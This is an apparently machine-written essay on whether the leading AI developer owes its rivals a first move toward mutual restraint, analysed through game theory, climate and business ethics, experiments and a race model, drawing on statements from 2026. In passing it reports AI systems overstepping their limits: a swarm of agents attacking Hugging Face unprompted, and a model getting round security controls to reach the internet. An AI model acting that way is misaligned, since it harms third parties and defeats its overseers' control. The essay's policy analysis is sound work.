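# Whether the leading AI developer has a special duty to propose restraint first

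## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete for customers, staff and money, and each has commercial reasons to release a stronger system before the others. In 2026, several people who run these companies said publicly that the work was moving too fast for safety to keep up. If they are right, someone has to slow down, or at least offer to. That raises the ethical question of whether the leading company has a stronger duty to go first than the companies behind it.

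The *leader* is the developer with the most capable system. A *follower* is a developer that is behind the leader and still competing to catch up. The *capability frontier* is the capability of the most advanced system any developer has. A *lead* is the time the nearest follower, working at full speed, would need to reach the leader's present capability. *Restraint* means slowing, pausing or limiting the development or release of more capable systems for the sake of safety.

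### The calls of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools that would let the world control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they explained that nobody was likely to because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure to keep going. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in his own comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

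On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower rate of improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. His plan has three steps:

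1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, though Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead over China meanwhile.

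Anthropic took the first step at once and alone. Amodei was careful to add that pacing does not mean a halt to training.

His rivals answered quickly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to let in evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* dismissed the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

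This was less agreement than it seemed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Altman's concrete promise was evaluators, which don't slow development by themselves but make it possible to check a promise to slow down once someone has made one.

The title of Kim's column, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, describes that month fairly but fits what came after a little less well. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their systems better. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Lotz (2026),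 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to a security incident. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published their own call for limits on 30 November.

Anthropic was meanwhile developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who reviewed the company's internal data at its invitation (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Amodei published his September essay while METR was still at work, so the finding cannot show whether he acted on the essay afterwards. It does give an idea of how much speed Anthropic could lose by slowing down.

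### Why it is hard to start

Two simple models from game theory describe the difficulty differently. In both, developers A and B each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes for each developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer most wants to race while the other holds back:

| | B restrains | B races |
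|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 3 each.

The *assurance game* differs in one respect. Each side now prefers mutual restraint to everything else, including a solo run to the front:

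| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice is whatever it expects B to choose, whether restraint or racing. Two developers who both want to slow down can therefore keep racing indefinitely because each expects the other to race.

If we treat the numbers as amounts and not just ranks, we can calculate how confident A must be that B will restrain. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains, *g* what A gains by joining a restrained rival instead of racing past it, and *a* what A loses by restraining alone instead of racing alongside B. Restraint is the better bet when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which (if *g* is positive) means when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *g*). In the assurance table *g* and *a* are both 1, so A needs to think B is more likely than not to restrain. If the loss from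 restraining alone were half as large, the threshold would fall to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma *g* is −1, so no level of confidence is enough.

A first mover can achieve different things in the two games. In the assurance game, if A visibly restrains itself and cannot easily reverse course, B's best reply is to follow, and A gets its best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same act gives B its best outcome and A its worst. A can still usefully promise to restrain itself if B does too. If the promise binds, B must choose between 3 (both restrain) and 2 (neither does), and it will choose 3. But once B has held back, A would do better by breaking its word, so B needs some way to check. As a means of checking, Amodei's evaluators matter more than their modest effect on speed would suggest.

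Developers' own statements suggest both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described a prisoner's dilemma when he commented on the July statement that, by default, it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to push on. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, which is what players of an assurance game lack. Altman and Brockman also seemed to describe an assurance problem when they complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) recounted.

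Words are weak evidence here, though. In both tables each developer is better off when the other restrains, whatever it plans to do itself, so a company that intends to race still has reason to say it wants to slow down. Acts that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence, but the company may have other motives for them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", after one of its models had got round security controls and reached the internet. A company might pause for that reason without caring what its rivals do. The two developers may also have different preferences. If A has those in the assurance table and B has those in the prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does.

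A and B are also equals in both tables. If one had a lead, the numbers would change, most obviously the loss from restraining alone, and the case for a special duty has to start from such differences.

### Proposing, promising and stopping

"Going first" can mean any of three acts, and much of the argument about who should begin runs them together.

*Proposing* is publicly offering rivals or governments terms for mutual restraint, without yet slowing down. It requires the least sacrifice of the three, but it still requires some. Pachocki wanted developers to set their common limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). To make the case, he published OpenAI's internal figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much more recent model. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety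 Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that he acknowledged this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

The proposer also chooses the terms, which can burden some developers more than others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A naive common limit would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the threshold than it is. But Pachocki also asked for "other measurements" and acknowledged the difficulty of comparing laboratories, so the objection applies more to the proposal's details than to its central idea.

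The main risk of a proposal is that nothing happens. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading efforts might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. More than three years later, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) reported that there was still no formal agreement to slow down. Pachocki named no limit or starting date. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no public answer from any other laboratory a day after he published.

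A *conditional commitment* is a public promise to restrain oneself if named others do the same, or if a stated condition holds. Pachocki's proposal would become one if OpenAI promised to stop at a particular figure provided that, say, Anthropic and Google did too. The promisor gives up little until the others accept, and then it and its rivals all have to slow down. A rival may accept and then cheat. The promisor may also evade its own promise if it alone judges whether the condition holds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a conditional commitment of a sort, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the condition had been met.

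*Unilateral restraint* is slowing or stopping before any rival has agreed to do so. This sets the developer back immediately, whatever its rivals do, and if they carry on, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. Anthropic's delay is an example. Amodei said that the company would use the time to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

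These sacrifices are modest. The delay is only six weeks, and Amodei admitted in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Still, the company did not wait for a rival to sign, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

A duty to do one of these things does not imply a duty to do the next. Someone who ought to offer a truce need not stop fighting if the other side refuses. Likewise, a developer could owe its rivals a serious proposal, because proposing takes little effort and might work, without owing them a unilateral pause, which requires a large sacrifice and might achieve nothing. A duty to pause does not imply a duty to make a proposal either. A company whose model keeps escaping its controls should stop training it, whether or not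 the company has any terms to offer the industry.

### What would make the duty special

Everyone on a beach has some duty to help a swimmer in trouble. This is a *general duty* because it applies to anyone able to help. A *special duty* falls on a single party, or binds it more strongly than others, because of its position or its past acts. The lifeguard on shift has a special duty because of their position, and a person who pushed the swimmer in has one because of that act. Either kind of duty can be *pro tanto*, which means it has real weight but stronger considerations can outweigh it. A lifeguard who leaves one swimmer to save three others still had a duty to the first, but the need to save the three outweighed it.

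Nearly all claims about the leader's duty describe a pro tanto duty, one that other considerations can outweigh. Someone can hold that the leader has a duty to restrain itself first but should not do so this year, because a reckless follower would overtake it. The objection that a pause would be dangerous may therefore show that the duty is outweighed, but not that it doesn't exist.

Calling a duty special is a further claim, which we can test by imagining two developers that differ only in position. They have the same safety practices, resources and promises, and their models pose the same dangers. If the duty moves to the new leader when they swap places, the lead grounds it. If both developers have the duty equally before and after the swap, it is a general duty.

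Much of what people ask of the leading developer applies to other frontier companies too. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and a company in third place can do that as well as one in first. Anthropic's duty to keep its evaluators comes from its public promise, so it would still have that duty if it fell behind.

Past acts need more care because two real developers seldom have the same history. If one of them started the race years ago and has since dropped back, it still owes whatever it owed for starting the race. But if the leader's position is now driving the others on, responsibility for that passes to whoever is in the lead.

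Three grounds might shift the duty onto the leader. The first is *leverage*, the ability to change what other parties do. The developer that rivals watch and chase may be the only one whose restraint would alter their plans. The second is the *safety buffer*, the part of a lead that a developer can use for caution before a follower catches up, which only the leader has. The third is *causal responsibility*, the share of the danger, or of the race behind it, that a developer's own acts bring about. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The argument against all three is that a careful leader should keep its lead because it can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices more forcefully from the front.

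## Leverage, and whether power to move rivals creates a duty to start

The case from leverage does not depend on anything the leader did in the past. A company could have overtaken everyone last month through honest good work and would still have the duty, as long as it is now the one that can get the others to slow down. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Mutual restraint among developers would prevent grave harm.
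2. The leader can do more than any other developer to bring mutual restraint about.
3. Whoever can do more to prevent grave harm, at a bearable cost, has a stronger duty to do it.
4. So the leader has a stronger duty than the others to start.

Anyone who rejects the claim about harm has no reason to want a truce. The open questions are whether power creates duties and whether the leader has as much power over its rivals as people assume. The conclusion also doesn't quite follow, since the developer that should do the most for an agreement need not be the one that should propose it first.

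### Power as a source of duty

Philosophers have mostly studied this question in the context of climate change, where everyone would gain if all countries cut their emissions, but each country would prefer the others to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes first-order responsibilities to cut emissions or bear the cost of cutting them from second-order responsibilities to get others to meet their first-order ones. A government that taxes carbon is acting on a second-order responsibility. The entry credits the distinction to Onora O'Neill and its use for climate change to Simon Caney's "Two Kinds of Climate Justice" (2014).

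In the AI race, slowing down would be a first-order responsibility. The leverage argument is about getting rivals to slow down, which would be a second-order one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the question of who should act from the question of who should pay. A poor country may be the right place to replace fossil fuels with clean technology, while a rich country ought to pay for it. Similarly, the leader might be the right developer to begin, while followers share some of the loss, for example by promising not to use the pause to overtake it. If they refuse, the leader stands to lose more, and its duty may weaken or lapse.

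Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, holds that responsibility increases with power. If two people can both influence whether a university sells its fossil fuel investments, Caney thinks the one with more influence has the greater responsibility to act, other things being equal. The leverage argument relies on a very similar principle.

But two of his other claims give less support to singling out the leader. Caney thinks that agents who have more than their fair share should act before those who have less, which would pick out the richest developer, not necessarily the most advanced one. He also finds it plausible, as Holly Lawford-Smith holds, that everyone has a duty to signal willingness to cooperate. If a public proposal is just a detailed way to signal this, every frontier company has a duty to make one, whatever its place in the race.

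David Miller's "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) discusses a capacity principle, on which the job of putting a bad situation right falls to whoever is best able to do it. Miller points out that "best able" combines how effective someone would be with how heavy the burden on them would be. The strongest swimmer on the beach may also be the most frightened of attempting the rescue. The leading AI developer could easily be in that position, with the most influence over the race and the most to lose by using it. The principle also ignores how the danger came about, and Miller did not think capacity alone could settle who is responsible.

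Iris Marion Young (2006), writing about sweatshops and other injustices that many people produce together, suggested four considerations for deciding who should do what: power over the process, privilege (how much someone gains from it), interest in changing it, and collective ability (being already organised to act together). Power and privilege may point to the leader, but interest doesn't, because a catastrophe would hurt every developer. Collective ability belongs to groups, so it favours the companies acting jointly over waiting for one of them to act.

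### Ruggie's objection and Wood's reply

The dispute about leverage is sharpest in business ethics. John Ruggie, the United Nations special representative on business and human rights, had to decide when a company is responsible for abuses by others, such as a supplier mistreating its workers. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, recounts that Ruggie based responsibility on impact, the harm that a company causes or contributes to, and at first rejected leverage.

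Ruggie's main objection to leverage-based responsibility was that it assumes "can implies ought". The familiar principle is the reverse, that you can only have a duty to do what you are able to do. If ability were enough to create a duty, a rich company would be responsible for harms it had nothing to do with. Ruggie also feared that companies would end up doing the work of governments without democratic legitimacy, that governments would then have less reason to build their own abilities, and that people would manipulate the rule to push their responsibilities onto whoever had money.

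A 2009 draft of ISO 26000, an international guide to social responsibility, said that more leverage generally means more responsibility to use it. Ruggie wrote to the drafters that November to object, and they cut back or removed much of this language. The guide published in 2010 says that an organisation does not always have a responsibility to use its influence just because it can.

Wood concedes a good deal of this. A prosperous Canadian company with no connection to Cambodia does not, in his view, have a duty to improve the lives of Cambodian children simply because it could. But he thinks that leverage creates a duty when four conditions hold together:

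- The company has a morally significant connection to the people at risk or to those endangering them.
- It can make an appreciable difference.
- It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
- The threat is substantial.

Wood builds these conditions from the duty to rescue. A stranger passing a drowning child has to help only if the need is urgent and the sacrifice small. Where there is already a connection, Wood thinks we can ask for a greater sacrifice and accept a lower chance of success. He also discusses bystanders who watch an attack that none of them could stop alone. Each still has a duty to try to get the others to act together. This is about as close as his article comes to the AI race, where no single developer can end the danger but one could try to organise the rest.

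Ruggie later partly accepted this view. His 2011 *Guiding Principles* ask companies to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products or operations through a business relationship, even if the companies did not contribute to them. They add that a company with too little leverage to do this should look for ways to get more.

Wood includes competitors, as well as suppliers, among those through whom a company can exert leverage. The connection his conditions require can come from the company's own products if they are closely related to the threat. Every frontier developer has that connection, because they all build the kind of system that the others fear. A chance of catastrophe is also a substantial threat. So if the leading AI developer differs from the others on Wood's conditions, it must be because it can do more or because it has less to lose by acting.

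Wood also describes leverage-based duty as a duty to make a reasonable effort. A leader that offered fair terms, listened to objections and was refused would have met this duty, at least until circumstances changed. The duty weakens as the sacrifice it requires grows, so it supports proposing restraint more strongly than promising it, and promising it more strongly than stopping alone.

This answers the complaint about "can implies ought" fairly well. Ruggie's worry about governments is harder to dismiss. If the public looks to the leading company to restrain the industry, politicians may feel they have less to do, and nobody elected the company. I think that is a reason for the leader not to decide the terms of restraint, but it could still have a duty to propose some. Amodei asked governments to take part in two of the three steps of his plan.

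Wood and Tom Sorell, whom Wood quotes at length, also disagree about whether power creates responsibility, which matters for whether the leader's duty is special at all. Sorell thinks wealth and power are means of carrying out a responsibility, not sources of one, so a company that loses its power keeps its obligations and just becomes less able to meet them. If he is right, all frontier developers have the same duty to work for mutual restraint, and the leader has to do more only because it has greater means, whereas on Wood's view the leader's duty is itself stronger. The company should act in nearly the same way on either view while it leads. If it falls behind, Sorell would still hold it to the same duty, while Wood would say that part of the duty has gone.

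### Do rivals follow a good example?

Whether the leader can move its rivals is an empirical question. Economists have studied leading by example in the laboratory for more than twenty years, usually by letting one player choose before the rest. Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden (2003) used a public bad, a shared harm that grows as players make individually profitable investments. When a leader held back first, the others invested less too, though the effect was modest. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) found that groups contributed more to a common fund when one member contributed first, especially when that leader could also exclude people from the group. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) asked groups of players with unequal wealth to raise enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. Groups did better when the rich players showed early that they would make up the difference.

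So people do respond to someone who goes first. But an AI company fears that if it holds back, rivals will overtake it and take the prize, and players in a contribution game have no such race to win.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, restored the prize. They recruited people online, paired them up and told each to run a company racing another to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, so the average race took nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end got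 a prize of 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, in which a player lost everything they had earned in the task. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A player in the 90% version who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds and then won would have a 60% chance of losing everything.

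Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.607, so a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Equivalently, participants took less risk after a rival played safe, which is the effect a leader would hope for.

Position in the race also mattered, though this result is shakier. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also seems to disappear among players who had just taken a risk while their rival played safe. For them, the reported coefficients add up to a slight rise in Unsafe choices as their lead grew. Being in front may make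 careful players more careful but have little effect on players who got ahead by taking risks.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play differently when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They found the effects of the rival's behaviour and of race position in exploratory analyses afterwards, and they warn against reading the coefficients as the causal effect of one round on the next. Moreover, a reckless player could ruin only themselves, so participants had no shared catastrophe to avert and less reason than AI developers to want mutual restraint.

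More importantly for the leverage argument, the 0.607 applies to a player who was level with their rival. It gives some support to the idea that developers react to each other. But the claim about the leader's greater power requires that a leader's restraint move a follower more than a follower's restraint moves a leader, and the figure isn't evidence either way on that.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if people copied whatever earned the most. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful players began safely and then copied their rival. At 60% they began with Unsafe and then copied, and at 10% they always chose Unsafe. So a safe start spreads if the racers expect to bear much of the danger themselves. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone else as well as the companies, and each company may count only part of the total harm in its own decisions.

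In the real race, Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. That looks like a rival following an example, but the promise involved little loss of speed, and from a single case we can't tell whether OpenAI would have done it anyway.

### How unilateral restraint can disappoint

In a well-known result from climate economics, Michael Hoel (1991) showed that if one country cuts its emissions on its own before negotiating, the eventual agreement can be weaker, and total emissions can even be higher, than if it had waited. Without an agreement, other countries may pollute more in response, which cancels part of the cut.

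This could happen between AI developers. Suppose the leader would accept a year's delay in return for a year's delay by its nearest follower. If it first delays by six months without getting anything in return, the follower already has half of what it wanted and may offer less for the rest. A proposal or a conditional commitment avoids this problem because the leader keeps its delay to trade with. But a leader that has stopped has shown that it means what it says, and if its rivals are in an assurance game, this could be worth more to them than a better bargaining position is to the leader.

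Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how far one developer's restraint would spread. In his model, three identical developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's stake. When they race, each devotes 50% of its computing power to research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut research to 0.06% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

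Gan then held one developer to a lower research share and let the other two respond in whatever way served them best:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' share (50% before) | Catastrophe if it acts alone | Catastrophe if all keep to the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even in the top row, where one developer gives up almost all of its research, its rivals slow down only partly. The result is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

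We can use Gan's formulas to work out how much of that comes from leverage. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). When all three race, *H* is about 1.39, the average of the figures for their separate programmes. If one programme's figure drops to 0.06 and the other two stay at 1.39, the average falls to about 0.94. The restrained developer would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 61% even if its rivals did not respond. Their response lowers it further, to 57%. About 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the developer's own slower work, and about 4 from its influence on the others.

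This is a problem for the leverage argument, because in the model the best reason for one developer to slow down is that it would itself add less danger, and all three developers have that reason equally.

Gan found that a small act of restraint can make rivals speed up. They slow down in return only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers, and they speed up if it is worth less. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows a little. The prize must be worth more than 3 times the guaranteed amount with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five.

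Restraint by one developer improves the others' chances of winning. If the prize is most of what they could hope for, they now have more to protect and less to gain from hurrying. If it is small compared with what they already have, better odds mainly give them more reason to compete. The threshold rises steeply with the number of developers, which suggests that a leader has less influence over a crowded field than over a single close rival.

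I wouldn't put much weight on Gan's exact percentages. He describes his numbers as illustrative, and he took the 75% and several other inputs from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project. His developers also start level, so none of them is a leader in the relevant sense. Each picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold. Gan's developers therefore cannot see a rival slow down, take it as a sign of good faith and reciprocate, as people in the experiments often did.

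Real companies have shareholders and strong reasons to calculate, so they probably resemble the developers in Gan's model more than strangers playing for small sums online. But if the assurance game describes companies at all well, they lack confidence in each other, and Gan's model leaves out how a first move would give them that confidence. His results are therefore stronger evidence against the hope that rivals will slow down out of pure self-interest than against the hope that they will reciprocate.

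Reciprocity would have to last, however. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common share does not hold, because each developer gains by speeding up again. A leader with enough leverage to get its rivals to sign such a pledge may not have enough to make them comply.

### Does leverage come from the lead?

So far we have assumed that the leader is the developer with the most influence. Wood lists what people usually mean when they say a company has leverage: size, profits, staff, a strategic position in a network, and access to powerful people. A company can have all of these without having the best product.

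Suppose a developer overtakes the leader in AI capability and nothing else changes, so the former leader still has more cash, more chips, more business customers and better contacts in government. The former leader would keep much of its influence. A company that rents computing power to its competitors can slow them down in ways that a company with a slightly better model can't. A company whose customers include banks and ministries could perhaps get them to demand safety tests from every supplier. In the experiments by Güth and colleagues, leaders were more effective when they could exclude others, but the leading AI developer may not have the power to exclude others from chips or customers.

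In September 2026, the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits this picture. As Gan describes it, the companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits but set no limit on speed. Nvidia was included because it makes the chips that much of the industry depends on, and it would have leverage over the race even if it never trained a frontier model. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is a good example of Young's collective ability. A company in fourth place could use those meetings to propose a limit on speed.

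Being in the lead does give a developer some leverage. Followers set their pace partly by what the leader releases, so a slower leader may relieve some of the pressure on them. The leader is also the first to see what the most capable systems do, and if it finds something alarming, its evidence could persuade people whom a general argument would not. It also has the most to offer in a bargain, because followers fear being left behind by what it does next.

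But a follower has leverage too. A leader that wants to slow down fears being overtaken by the company just behind it, and that company is best placed to remove the fear. A checkable promise from the nearest follower not to overtake might do more to bring about restraint than anything the leader could say. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants responded to a rival's last move, and nothing in their main result suggests that only the player in front can start a run of safe choices.

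The claim that the leader can do *more than any other developer* is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may well be true in a race between two companies with similar resources. If a follower controls the chips or has influence with the government, the leverage argument gives that follower the stronger duty, and supporters of the argument ought to accept this. They can still fairly say that a lead is one source of leverage, and that a duty which varies by degree, as Wood's does, grows with that leverage.

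The leader, more clearly than anyone else, can make an agreement pointless by staying out. Without the leader, the capability frontier keeps moving at the leader's speed whatever the rest have signed, whereas if the third-placed company refuses to join, the others can still hold the frontier back until that company catches up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a duty not to thwart collective efforts among second-order responsibilities, and this duty applies especially strongly to the leader. It ought to answer serious proposals and have a good reason for turning one down.

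That is a duty to respond, though, and it can bind a leader that never made a proposal of its own. If OpenAI's chief scientist suggests common limits while another company is in the lead, that company can do a great deal for mutual restraint by agreeing. The leader has to propose limits first only if nobody else will, or if an offer from anyone else would carry less weight. An offer from someone else could also carry more weight, since rivals may suspect the leader of trying to freeze the race while it is winning.

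## Why a leader's proposal is distrusted and what makes it believable

A company that is six months ahead and asks everyone to stop is also asking to stay six months ahead. Its rivals can't see its motives, and a halt would suit it whether or not it cares about safety, so they suspect it of trying to protect its lead. A follower that asks for a halt faces the opposite suspicion, that it wants time to catch up and will keep working in secret while the leader keeps its word. Anthropic had this danger in mind in June 2026, when it called for a way to coordinate a pause. It wanted laboratories to be able to check that no bad actor could use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

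Neither suspicion depends on the proposer lying. The head of a leading company can fear the technology and also be glad that a halt would protect the company's market share. Rivals can learn more by working out what the company would lose under its proposed terms than by trying to judge sincerity from the tone of an essay.

### Three proposals from six months ahead

Count capability in months of progress at full speed, and suppose the follower is at 0 and the leader at 6. Without an agreement both would run at full speed for the next year. Someone now proposes one of three agreements, each lasting twelve months:

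- Everyone stops where they stand.
- The leader waits until the follower draws level, and then both continue at half speed.
- Everyone accepts the same capability ceiling, at 9, which is three months beyond the leader's present system.

This is where the two developers would be at the end of the year:

| | No agreement | All stop | Leader waits, then both at half speed | Ceiling at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
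| Leader's capability | 18 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Follower's capability | 12 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Progress the leader gives up | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Progress the follower gives up | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Lead that remains | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If both developers stop, each gives up a year of progress, but the leader sells the better product throughout and restarts with its lead intact. A leader that cared only about its rank would gladly propose this, and so would one that feared a catastrophe. The follower therefore learns almost nothing from the proposal about which kind of leader it is dealing with. If the follower proposes the same halt, the leader learns much more about the follower's motives, because the follower is offering to stay in second place.

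These inferences reverse when the leader waits. The leader gives up its whole lead, while the follower loses only three months of progress, so a leader interested only in rank would not carry out such an offer. A follower that proposes the same terms reveals nothing about its motives, since it would also choose them if it were buying time. The leader also takes a large risk, because in month six the follower has caught up and is still running at full speed, and only the follower's promise to slow down keeps it from taking the lead.

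The ceiling produces the same final figures but is better for the leader, who reaches 9 in month three and stays ahead until the follower arrives in month nine. How much the leader gives up depends on how high the ceiling is and how long it lasts. Neither developer would reach a ceiling of 30 within the year, so the leader could propose it and give up nothing. If the ceiling stayed at 9 but ended after six months, the follower would have reached only 6, and the leader would restart three months ahead. The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November are a ceiling of this kind, but he gave no figure, so OpenAI's rivals could not work out what the company was offering to give up.

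Leaders and followers are each believable when they propose terms that would sacrifice their own place or prospects, so neither is the more believable proposer in general. But a leader willing to make that sacrifice has an advantage, because it can visibly give up part of its lead now. A follower mostly gives up the chance to overtake later, which rivals have to take on trust for longer.

### Costly signals and small steps

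Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, worked out the logic of such sacrifices in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Some states in his models have the preferences of the assurance game and would keep to mutual restraint, while others would exploit a partner who held back. A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not. If the sacrifice is too small, both kinds of state will make it, and if it is too large, even the trustworthy will refuse.

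Giving up its lead can deter a leader that plans to cheat without deterring an honest one. The cheater has less to gain from cheating once its lead is gone. The honest leader still gets what it wanted, a rival that trusts it enough to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is honest. An honest leader would have a 40% chance of starting to wait for the follower, and a dishonest one a 5% chance. If the leader starts waiting, the follower's confidence should rise to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 77%. That is above the one-half threshold in the earlier assurance table, so the follower would restrain itself. If the leader had instead proposed that everyone stop, and both kinds of leader were equally likely to propose that, the follower's confidence would have stayed at 30%.

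But few leaders would stake six months on a rival they distrust. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more cautious method, *graduated reciprocation*, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule whatever the other side says, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. The concession should be easy to check and leave the side making it able to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger.

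A leader that is 26 weeks ahead could announce a two-week delay, let outside evaluators confirm it, and ask the follower to do something comparable. If the follower did, the leader could offer four weeks. If the follower ignored two such delays, the leader could stop with 22 weeks of its lead left. Starting small protects the leader, but a dishonest leader could also accept a two-week delay, so the delays will persuade the follower only if they get longer.

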